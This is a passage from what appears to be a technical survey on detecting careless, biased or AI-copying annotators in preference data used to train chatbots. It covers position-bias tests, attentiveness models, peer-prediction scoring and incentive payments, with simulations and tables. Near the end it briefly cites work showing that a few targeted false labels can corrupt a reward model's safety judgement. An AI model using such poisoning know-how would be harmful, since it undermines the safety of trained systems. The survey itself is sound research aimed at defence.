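2. The checker fits the model with a penalty that holds every habit at zero, then gradually loosens it. Habits enter the model one after another, with the strongest usually first.
3. A fair annotator is as likely to enter after their decoy as before it. The number of decoys that beat their annotators therefore estimates how many fair people the checker is flagging, and the checker sets the threshold so that this estimate is at most, say, 10% of the flags.

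In simulations with 100 fair annotators and 50 biased ones, the test flagged more than 48 of the biased ones on average. Between 10% and 13% of the annotators it flagged were fair, close to the 10% target.

On real data, Xu and colleagues had no list of biased annotators to check against, but they could inspect the click counts. In one task, 94 volunteers made 14,011 judgements of which of two faces was older, and the test flagged 17 of the volunteers. Three had chosen the same side every time, and another had clicked left 191 times and right 9 times. Removing the side preferences from the estimate also brought the ranking of similar faces closer to their true ages. But one of the 17 had clicked left 32 times and right 48 times, and someone with no side preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. In a comparison of universities, the test flagged someone who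 had given only one label.

The test considers both how often an annotator chooses the same side and how well those choices match the crowd's overall ranking. In a task about which text was harder to read, two annotators each chose the left-hand text six times out of six. The test flagged the one who agreed with the ranking on three of the six, but not the one who agreed on five. Ranking items this way requires many people to have compared them, which doesn't happen in users' private conversations. A developer could instead score the models that wrote the responses, or count only clicks and collect a longer record from each person.

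A skew to one side can also be the developer's fault. In a comparison of distorted copies of a photograph, all 20 flagged annotators favored the left option. Xu and colleagues checked the website and found that it selected the left button by default.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, added personal taste to the model. HodgeRank is the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition, and the extended version is

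Y = (θ_i + δ_ai) − (θ_j + δ_aj) + γ_a + noise,

where δ_ai is how much more annotator *a* likes item *i* than the crowd does. They fitted the model to 70% of the face labels and predicted the rest. Over 20 random splits, the average test error was 0.4455, compared with 0.5716 for a single common ranking. The improvement combines personal rankings with position habits, so it does not show how much the habits contributed.

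In the photograph task, nine of the ten people whose personal rankings initially stood out were habitually clicking on one side. Their choices had nothing to do with the images, so the model gave all the images nearly equal scores for them, which put these people far from the common ranking. A checker should therefore test for a position habit before treating an unusual ranking as a sincere preference. The face data had about 149 labels per person on only 30 faces, which was enough to estimate personal rankings. This is harder for chatbot users because they rarely see the same response twice.

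### Showing the same comparison twice

A developer can also repeat a comparison and see whether the person reverses their choice. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability *p* each time, and the two choices are independent, then

P(reversal) = 2 × p × (1 − p).

If *p* is the same for every comparison, a reversal rate of 18% implies *p* = 0.9, 32% implies 0.8, and 50% implies coin tossing. But an 18% rate could also come from someone who tosses a coin both times on 36% of comparisons and has a firm preference on the rest. That person is perfectly consistent on most of the data rather than slightly unreliable everywhere.

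Swapping the sides on the second showing helps separate position habits from other causes. These are the expected reversal rates for five kinds of annotator:

| Behaviour | Same sides | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 0% | 100% |
| Picks their usual favourite 90% of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Clicks left on a random 30% of showings, otherwise follows a firm preference | 21% | 30% |
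| Always picks the longer response | 0% | 0% |

Repetition needs fewer labels than most other tests. Over 20 repeated comparisons, an annotator choosing at random would reverse about 10 choices, give or take 2, and one with *p* = 0.9 would reverse 3 or 4. But the test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so someone who always picks the longer response passes, as does someone who makes the same factual mistake twice. Annotators may also remember their first answer if the repeat comes too soon.

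Hired annotators can repeat comparisons as part of their work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider this method unsuitable for ordinary users, because a platform doesn't control what users ask and can't require them to label anything again.

### Responses from models of unequal strength

Cai and Li propose generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response more than half the time, while users who click at random will choose it half the time. The checker needs to know which model wrote each response but doesn't have to read either.

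Let μ be the chance that a fully attentive user prefers A's response, averaged over the prompts that the user writes. Let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

P(choose A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and a random clicker 50%.

The method estimates attentiveness by expectation–maximisation, the same alternating procedure that the Dawid–Skene model uses. In the simplest version, there are only two types of user, casual and attentive, and the checker knows μ:

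1. Guess the share of casual users and the attentiveness of each type.
2. Use each person's count of choices for A to compute the probability that the person belongs to each type.
3. Set each type's share to the average of those probabilities. Then re-estimate each type's attentiveness from its members' choices, counting each person in proportion to their probability of membership, and cut off any value below 0 or above 1.
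4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose μ is 0.8, casual users have an attentiveness of 0.2, and attentive users have 0.98. Casual users then choose A 56% of the time, and attentive users 79%. Choosing A in 16 of 20 comparisons is about 13 times as likely for an attentive user as for a casual one, while choosing it in 12 is nearly 7 times as likely for a casual user. The developer can then keep only people who are at least 95% likely to exceed some level of attentiveness, or rank everyone and drop the bottom fifth.

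Cai and Li prove that, when all users share a known μ, the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow. In simulations of the two-type model, the worst estimate was off by 12% with 200 users and 50 labels each, and by 0.5% with 800 users and 200 labels each. These estimates describe the whole crowd, and how well one user can be judged still depends on how many labels that user has given.

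To tell an attentive user from a random one reliably, a developer might want their expected rates to lie four standard errors apart. The rates differ by μ − 0.5, and the standard error is about 0.5 / √n, so

n = (2 / (μ − 0.5))².

| μ | Labels needed per user |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 1,600 |

With a cut-off halfway between the two rates, the checker would misjudge about 2% of each type. Telling a fully attentive user from a half-attentive one at μ = 0.7 takes 400 labels, because the gap is half as large. Two successive versions of a chatbot may be so close in quality that μ is near 0.55, and few people will label 1,600 comparisons if they are asked only occasionally.

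### Training on the filtered labels

Cai and Li tested the whole process on simulated users. A reward model played the attentive user by choosing whichever response it scored higher, and coin tosses supplied the careless labels. There were 400 users with up to 50 labels each. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version:

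| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering recovered more than half of the possible gain when the models differed in strength. It recovered none when the models were equally strong, because attentive and careless users then choose A equally often. Filtering raised the win rate by one to eight points in all eight comparisons, which covered two trained models, two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were attentive, and a stricter filter did better when more were careless.

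These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated users followed almost exactly the behaviour the formula describes, and the reward model that stood in for attentive users also judged the trained models. Real users might be careless only on long responses, or attentive but wrong.

Real votes suggest the second possibility matters. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the website, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of a sample of comparisons. Two experts who checked the facts in the same responses preferred it in 89% and 87%. If the experts' average stands in for μ, Cai and Li's formula puts the users' average attentiveness at about 0.8. But *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap in agreement between users and experts to users' mistakes and overlooked factual errors, so a low η can mean lack of skill as well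 as lack of attention.

The same paper describes a related test that compares each vote with past votes on the same two models. For each new vote, the checker computes *p*, roughly the share of past votes that favoured the same model at least as strongly. It then adds up −2 × log(p) over the user's votes and flags the user if the total is too large to be chance. The developers tried this on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, of whom 13 were abnormal. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, many of whom had behaved normally some of the time. *SciArena* (2025), a similar website for questions about scientific literature, adopted this test.

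This test also works only when the models are unequal. If past votes split evenly, *p* is 0.5 for a vote one way, which adds 1.4 to the total, and 1 for a vote the other way, which adds nothing. The threshold rises by about 2 with each vote, so comparisons of evenly matched models make a flag less likely, whichever way the user votes.

### Attentive users who look careless

The formula multiplies η by μ − 1/2, so a user's choices reveal only the product. As Cai and Li warn, even unlimited labels can't distinguish a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 from a user with μ = 1 and η = 0.2, because both choose A 60% of the time.

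Cai and Li's main remedy is to assume that everyone has the same μ and to estimate it by having experts label a few dozen comparisons, which requires reading the content. An error in the shared value does little harm because it rescales everyone's estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking of users mostly unchanged. In their simulations, the method identified attentive users about as well with an estimated μ as with the true value.

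A bigger problem is that μ varies with what people ask about. *Chatbot Arena* compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an AI judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons about programming games in Python but only 53% about film recommendations. If a checker assumed that μ was 0.7 for everyone, a perfectly attentive person who asked only for film recommendations and chose GPT-4 53% of the time would get an estimated attentiveness of 0.15. The filter would then remove people for asking questions that both models answer well.

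Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic and estimating μ for each group. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two known groups, whose true values were 0.6 and 0.9, the method recovered both values. They also suggest having a reward model estimate each user's μ from the prompts and responses. The check would then depend on content, and grouping users by topic usually requires looking at the prompts too.

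Some users may sincerely prefer the weaker model, perhaps because it writes shorter answers. Suppose μ is 0.7 and such a user chooses A in only 35 of 100 comparisons. Solving the formula gives η = −0.75, which the method raises to 0, the value for a random clicker. But a random clicker would choose A 35 or fewer times in only about one of every 600 sets of 100 comparisons, so this user is clearly not choosing at random. A checker who looked for rates well below one half could separate such users from random clickers, but not from saboteurs who deliberately pick the worse response.

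The opposite error is just as likely. If model A is stronger and also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer answer will choose A nearly every time and be ranked among the most attentive users. Filtering then favours users who like model A's style, which biases the training data toward that style.

### Changes within one person

Position tests and Cai and Li's model don't account for changes in a person over time, but people get tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may also change what annotators prefer. They predict, for instance, that strained annotators will favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels came from strained annotators, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, the overall rate of choosing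 these responses would rise by 3 percentage points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

Their proposal includes several signs that a label-only checker could look for using timestamps and annotator identifiers: drift within a work session, sudden changes in the distribution of labels (for example, after new instructions), and changes that appear in many annotators at once. Checking whether drift follows exposure to disturbing prompts requires topic tags or the prompts themselves.

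The proposal's other measures use the text of the finished chatbot's answers rather than the labels. They include the number of validating phrases per 100 words or word fragments, and the balance between validating users' feelings and suggesting practical steps. These measures could show that a chatbot has an unusual emotional style, but not that tired or distressed annotators caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it on annotators' records.

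Drift is hard to detect in one annotator. Suppose an annotator chooses the stronger model 70% of the time in the first 100 comparisons of a session and 55% in the next 100. The difference is only 2.2 standard errors. If ten annotators showed the same average decline, it would be about seven standard errors. That would be good evidence that the group's choices changed, but not that any particular member had stopped paying attention. The developer would also have to shuffle the order of the prompts, since harder comparisons late in the session would also lower the rate.

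### What is lost without identifiers

Without annotator identifiers, a developer can't test individuals but can compute averages for the whole crowd, such as how often people choose the left response or the stronger model. The developer can use those averages to detect a preselected button or a general decline in attention, but not to identify whose labels to remove. Averages can also hide opposite biases, since the overall split would be 50% if half the crowd always clicked left and the other half always clicked right.

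Chatbot Arena's developers could test individual visitors because they had IP addresses, although several people can share one address. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the released votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data omit voters' identities and that one person may have cast several votes, so it treats every vote as a separate user, which leaves no individual's record to test. A random code for each person would be enough for these tests, but it would still reduce privacy by linking everything that person labelled.

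HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues use list positions in place of annotators. They argue that the positions carry useful information because they differ in estimated reliability and scoring patterns, and because training on the resulting labels improved the chatbots. The first three positions had higher and less variable scores, while the fourth and fifth had larger gaps between the two responses.

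That pattern is weak evidence of differences between people. The fourth and fifth positions cover only responses on which the first three scores disagreed, so they would look different even if every annotator behaved identically. The training gains are also ambiguous because they may come from dropping the extra ties.

Each position also mixes many people's scores, so the method gives a careless person's score the same reliability as a careful person's in that position. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute may add noise. They could test it by shuffling the scores within each list and running the method again. If the gains remained, they could not have come from knowing who gave which score.

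## Can label patterns expose annotators who copy an AI or one another?

Copying raises agreement, so a checker who trusts agreement will rate copyists highly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in that work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that AI-writing detectors can't help when an annotator only chooses between A and B. They instead use a form of peer prediction to look for copyists in the labels.

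### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Peer prediction scores a person's answers by what they reveal about other people's answers, without an answer key. The simplest version rewards matches. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an early computer game that paired strangers, showed them both an image and gave them points for typing the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. Rewarding matches therefore encourages people to guess the popular answer.

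Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, developed a better score called correlated agreement. With two possible labels, it is

score = (agreement on the same comparison) − (agreement across different comparisons).

For the second term, the checker compares one annotator's label on one comparison with a colleague's label on another. Suppose an annotator always chooses left and a colleague chooses left 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of the comparisons they share, but the annotator's "left" also matches 60% of the colleague's labels on other comparisons, so the score is zero. An annotator who clicks at random also scores zero. The numerator of Cohen's kappa uses the same subtraction. When annotators can give graded labels, two labels count as a match if they occur together more often on the same comparison than on different ones,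 so "A clearly better" may match "A slightly better".

Correlated agreement doesn't solve the problem of copying. Suppose left deserves to win half the time, honest annotators have an accuracy of 0.8 and err independently, and copyists all submit the labels of an AI with an accuracy of 0.9:

| Pair | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
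| One honest, one who always chooses left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One honest, one copyist | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Two copyists | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The copyist scores higher than an honest annotator even when all the colleagues are honest, because the AI is more accurate than they are.

### Removing the agreement that comes from an AI

Zhang and colleagues compare annotators only within groups of comparisons to which the checker's own AI gave the same label. The method has four steps:

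1. The checker has an AI label some or all of the comparisons.
2. The checker sorts those comparisons into groups by the AI's label.
3. For each of an annotator's comparisons in a group, the checker picks a colleague who also labelled it and records whether they agree. The checker then takes the colleague's label on a randomly chosen comparison from the same group, and subtracts a point if it matches the annotator's original label.
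4. The checker averages the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

In the example above, a copyist whose labels are identical to the checker's AI labels would choose left on every comparison in the group that the AI labelled "left". In that group, an honest colleague matches the copyist 74% of the time, whether the checker compares their labels on the same comparison or on different ones, so the copyist's score falls to zero. Two copyists also score zero, because they match 100% of the time either way.

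Honest annotators keep a positive score because each notices some of the AI's mistakes. In the same group, they still agree on 68% of the comparisons they share. Each now chooses left 74% of the time, so their labels on different comparisons match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. The difference is about 0.06.

That score shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate. At an accuracy of 0.99, it would be 0.007, and a checker would need far more labels to distinguish it from zero. An honest annotator who happened to share nearly all of the AI's judgements would also score close to zero and look like a copyist.

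### Conditions for the method to work

Real copyists don't submit exactly the same labels as the checker's AI. They may use a different model, and even the same model can give a different label when asked again. So some of the agreement between copyists can remain after the grouping.

The strongest guarantee requires that, given the checker's AI label, a copyist's label carry almost no further information about the true label or about another copyist's label. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no form of cheating can raise the expected score by more than a small margin over honest work.

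A weaker condition is enough if annotators either report their own judgement or give a label that ignores it, such as the AI's label or a random one. In that case, once the checker's AI label is fixed, the correlation between two honest annotators only has to be stronger than the correlation between two copyists or between a copyist and an honest annotator. The guarantee doesn't cover more elaborate strategies.

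To test both conditions, the researchers had five AI models label each item three times. One set of labels served as the checker's and the other two as those of copyists. They measured the remaining correlation between two sources of labels, *X* and *Y*, as

I = Σ_z P(z) × Σ_x,y |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) × P(y | z)|,

where *z* is the checker's AI label. The value is zero if *X* and *Y* are unrelated within every group, although random labels gave about 0.05 in practice. For preference data, they used MultiPref:

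| AI model | Two copyists using the model | Two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.226 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4 | 0.256 | 0.225 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.245 | 0.283 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.235 | 0.286 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.248 | 0.284 |

The stronger condition failed for every model, since none of the values for copyists is close to zero. The weaker condition held for four models, but two GPT-4 copyists remained more closely correlated with each other than two people were. GPT-4 copyists were less correlated with people than people were with each other, so a few of them in a mostly honest crowd should get low scores. With enough of them, though, they could outscore honest annotators.

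### Tests with simulated copyists

Nobody knows which annotators in existing datasets copied, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original annotators as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheats. They used MultiPref and a set of 3,459 social media comments that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. There were three types of cheat:

- AI copyists submitted an AI's label on every item.
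- Random clickers drew their labels at random, in the same proportions as the whole dataset.
- Biased clickers gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time and a random label otherwise.

Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results on MultiPref when the copyists and the checker both used GPT-4:

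| Method | Average AUC | AUC at the 10th percentile of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Score within AI-label groups | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Raw agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The older methods worked well with few copyists and got much worse as their share grew. An AUC below 0.5 means a method ranked cheats above original annotators more often than not. On the social media comments, the new method improved on plain correlated agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02.

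Even an AUC of 0.85 would lead to many false accusations. Suppose the scores of honest annotators and cheats follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of honest annotators would then catch about 57% of cheats. Among 1,000 annotators, 100 of them cheats, it would flag 57 cheats and 90 honest people. Some apparent errors in the experiment may be correct detections, because the original annotators could include real copyists.

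The advantage on preference data also depended on which AI the copyists used. The checker used the same model as the copyists in each row:

| AI that the copyists used | Raw agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Score within AI-label groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
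| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For the four weaker models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better without any AI labels. This is probably because these models often disagreed with people, so annotators who copied them looked unreliable. GPT-4's labels were closer to people's. Before the grouping, they correlated more strongly with human labels than two experts' labels did with each other.

Annotators who copy an AI today can use much stronger models than GPT-4, so the first row is probably the most relevant. But the experiments don't show how well the method works with those models, and GPT-4 was the one that violated the weaker condition. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains between people may no longer reflect the truth. People could then earn higher scores for sharing mistakes.

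A checker may not know which AI the copyists used, so Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. This worked best overall when copyists chose at random between two models and the checker had labels from both. If every copyist used a different model, their labels would be less alike, and Dawid–Skene could identify many of the copyists as outliers.

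### How many comparisons must the AI read?

The checker's AI has to read the prompt and both responses to produce a label, so the method does not work from labels alone. However, the scoring uses only labels and identifiers, and no person needs to see the text.

The AI doesn't have to label every item, though. With AI copyists fixed at 15% of the crowd, average performance improved as the share of items the AI labelled rose from 20% to 100%. Labelling half the items was enough to beat plain correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 copyists on hatefulness labels. Where human and AI labels differed clearly, 20% could be enough. On MultiPref, the AI would still have to read about 2,100 comparisons to label 20%, each with a prompt and two responses.

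### Copying a colleague

When annotators copy one another, the label matrix already contains the labels they copied, so the checker doesn't need an AI. The obvious test looks for pairs of annotators who always agree. Two independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 would agree on all 20 shared comparisons about once in 2,200 times. MultiPref has 25,651 possible pairs, so if every pair were independent and shared 20 comparisons, about 11 would match perfectly by chance. With 40 shared comparisons, the expected number falls to 0.005.

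Copying is harder to distinguish from independent work when annotators are highly skilled. Two people with an accuracy of 0.95, working independently, would match on all 40 comparisons about 2% of the time. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 should make the same mistake on 1% of comparisons, but someone who copies a colleague with that accuracy repeats all of the colleague's mistakes, or 10%. The low-rank methods described earlier detect the same kind of excess agreement. The checker has to infer which labels are mistakes from everyone else's choices, and identical labels don't show who copied whom.

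### Paying people for honest comparisons

Economists originally developed peer prediction to set people's pay, so that honest work would earn more than guessing. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that uses three annotators and three responses. Annotator 1 compares A with B, annotator 2 compares C with B, and annotator 3 compares C with A. Code each choice as +1 for the first response named and −1 for the second. Annotator 1 then earns

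payment = s_1 × s_2 − s_1 × s_3.

If annotator 1 chooses A, the possible payments are:

| Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Payment to annotator 1 | The three choices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | A, then C, then B |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | C, then A, then B |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | A, then B, then C |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | A cycle |

An annotator who prefers response A to response B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, and should therefore expect other people to rank a third response above B more often than above A. The largest penalty applies only when the three choices form a cycle, so an annotator who expects colleagues to answer honestly earns the most by choosing the label least likely to create one. A developer can add a constant to the payments to keep them from being negative.

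If the three responses have a random true order and each annotator judges any pair correctly 80% of the time, honest annotators earn 0.24 on average. If everyone clicks at random or reports the same code every time, they earn zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no annotator gains by being the only one to depart from it. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with reversing every label.

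The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. It also assumes that annotators have similar tastes. When opinions are polarised, someone in a minority might earn more by hiding their preference. The proof also ignores motives other than pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the model, and a small bonus might not deter them.

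Chen and colleagues tested the formula on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they selected people of the same sex and similar age, mostly from the same region. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have received a positive payment, compared with about 50% when random choices replaced everyone's answers. The test shows that the formula favours real preferences over random ones, but not that it changes how people behave, because these people had ranked the sushi without any such payment. The formula would also be hard to use on existing chatbot data, because many prompts have only two responses.

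*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for annotators who rank several responses. An annotator gains a point for each pair of responses that another annotator ranks in the same order and loses one for each pair ranked in the opposite order. Four responses form six pairs, so an annotator whose ranking differs from the other's only in the order of two neighbouring responses earns 5 − 1 = 4 points.

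This rule works if annotators are more likely to see any two responses in their true order than in reverse. Each honest comparison is then more likely to match a colleague's than to contradict it. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proves that, if colleagues are honest, no ranking gives an annotator a better chance of reaching any given score than an honest one. This matters to annotators who must stay above a threshold to keep their jobs. In simulations, the rule's scores also responded more strongly to ranking quality than scores from the other methods tested, including the payment from *Carrot and Stick*. On the sushi data, real rankings generally scored better than random ones, although not at every threshold.

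Annotators could still all submit the same fixed ranking and get full marks. The paper proposes shuffling the responses separately for each annotator, and perhaps rephrasing them, so that "the first response" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. It acknowledges that annotators could still coordinate on some other feature, such as the authors' institutions if they are ranking papers.

An AI's ranking is that kind of shared feature, because an AI can read the responses in whatever order they appear. Under the 2026 rule, annotators who all submit the same AI ranking get the maximum score. The three-person payment also rewards copying. If everyone copies an AI with a consistent ranking, no cycles occur, and the average payment rises from 0.24 to 0.67 in the example above. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators can base their reports only on their own judgement.

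### When participants learn to coordinate

People can also coordinate without an AI. *Trick or Treat*, a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested an older payment rule that rewards matching reports. Small groups of online workers played a game about Halloween sweets. In each round, the computer chose one of two houses, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player privately received one sweet from that house and reported which kind it was. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier reports.

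In the first version, three players played 20 rounds. A player earned $1.50 for matching another player's report of M&M's and $1.20 for matching a report of gummy bears, but at most $0.30 for a mismatch. If everyone was honest, each would average $0.91 per round. Players found they could earn more by always reporting M&M's. The share of games in which all three did so rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% ended with everyone being honest. When both matches paid $1.50, 36% of games ended with everyone reporting gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

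Two other versions had four players and more complicated payments. In one, identical reports still paid each player $0.80, but any one player could get $0.90 by switching to the other report. In the other, identical reports paid only $0.15. Few groups then coordinated, but no game ended with every player reporting honestly. When Gao and colleagues instead paid a flat $0.90 per round, two-thirds of players told the truth throughout.

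The comparison favours flat pay because players could tell the truth without effort, by reporting the sweet on their screen. An annotator has to read two responses, and flat pay gives them no reason to read carefully. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that the players knew the payments but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium. Lehmann notes that repeated rounds also gave players time to learn to coordinate, which a developer could prevent.

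The experiment didn't test correlated agreement, which would pay nothing for always reporting M&M's because those reports also match across rounds. But Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating on another shared signal can still pay more than honest reporting.

Evidence that these payments improve honesty is generally weak. After reviewing more than 25 peer-prediction methods, Lehmann advises against using them yet, mainly because people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. Many of the studies meant to test these methods didn't explain the payment and simply told people that honesty would earn them the most. That message often made answers more accurate, but it may be false, since honesty earns the most only if other people are honest too.

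A simpler option is to mix a few questions with known answers into the work and pay annotators a bonus for getting them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 online workers labelling preference data, and suggests that realistic test questions can help identify the better annotators. Workers can't raise their bonus by matching one another's mistakes, but someone has to read the test questions and work out the right answers first.

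## Which errors leave no trace in the labels?

If all annotators make the same mistakes on the same comparisons, their labels can look exactly like those of accurate annotators. The checks in the earlier sections mostly compare labels with other labels, so they can miss these mistakes, but test questions with known answers can reveal them.

### A crowd that judges by tone

Suppose annotators should choose the more accurate response but instead choose the one that sounds more confident. Each follows this cue 90% of the time and slips the other 10%, independently of everyone else. The more confident response is the better one in 70% of comparisons. An annotator picks the better response either by following the cue when it is right or by slipping when it is wrong:

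accuracy = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

A second crowd might judge quality instead, with each annotator independently picking the better response 90% of the time, just as those in the first crowd pick the more confident one. The software shuffles the responses, so the better response and the more confident one are each equally likely to be on the left. Every possible label matrix therefore has the same probability under both crowds. A label-only check is a calculation on that matrix, so it cannot distinguish the two crowds, however many labels the developer collects.

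| Measure | Crowd judging quality | Crowd judging tone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rank of the table of agreement values | 1 | 1 |
| Triads that form a cycle | 9% | 9% |
| Choices reversed on a second showing | 18% | 18% |
| Accuracy estimated by Dawid–Skene | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 66% |

The cycle rates assume that the responses to a prompt have an order by tone, just as they have an order by quality.

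The tone crowd violates conditional independence. Two of its members are both wrong on 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 25% of comparisons, whereas two independent annotators with 66% accuracy would both be wrong on 12%. A checker can't calculate the first figure without the true labels. The rank-one fit succeeds because the annotators' slips are independent once the tone is fixed. When the fit is good, one hidden variable can explain the agreement, but that variable may not be quality.

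Hiring more annotators makes the merged labels look more certain without making them much more accurate. A majority of five follows the tone 99% of the time, which raises accuracy from 66% for a single annotator to just under 70%. When all five agree, the Dawid–Skene model puts the odds that their choice is correct at 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, but their choice is the better response only about 70% of the time. If tone favored the better response in only half of comparisons, the merged labels would be 50% accurate, and the model would still estimate each annotator's accuracy at 90%.

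Paying annotators for agreement can push them towards a cue such as tone. Under the correlated-agreement score, two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time earn 0.18 each, while two who glance at the tone and each follow it 90% of the time earn 0.32 each.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved a general limit on payment rules that use only people's reports and require no advance knowledge of the distribution of good reports. In some situations, any such rule pays everyone at least as well for using a shared shortcut as for evaluating honestly, and pays some people more. This is because the rule cannot distinguish the information it should reward from any other information that people share. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and can make the effort to read an essay or judge it by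 length, formatting and grammatical errors with almost no effort.

### Reversing every label

Suppose a software error swaps the winner and the loser in every recorded label, so the labels' accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Two annotators who agreed before the swap still agree after it, so the agreement matrix and its rank stay the same. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A becomes the same cycle in the opposite direction, and a consistent ranking is reversed but still consistent.

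This is why the earlier methods had to assume that annotators do better than chance on average. It is also why the error limit that Bonald and Combes proved depends on average reliability. The closer the average is to chance, the harder it is to tell an accurate crowd from an equally consistent crowd that is usually wrong.

A few known answers would show whether a crowd has reversed every comparison, but a partial reversal is harder to notice. Suppose annotators pick the better response 90% of the time on most topics, but share a misconception about medicines and pick the worse response 90% of the time on those prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are about medicines, their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Yet their cycle rate and their 82% agreement with each other are the same on every topic. The usual assumption that annotators beat chance on average also holds, so it doesn't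 help detect the error. Deliberate errors can be just as narrow. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of targeted false labels can badly damage a reward model's judgement of safety while barely changing its general chat score.

### When only some annotators follow the cue

A mixed crowd does leave a trace. Suppose 60 annotators judge quality with an accuracy of 80%, and 40 follow the tone 90% of the time. As before, the more confident response is better in 70% of comparisons. Using the skill numbers from the low-rank model, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is:

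- 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for two annotators who judge quality
- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two who follow the tone
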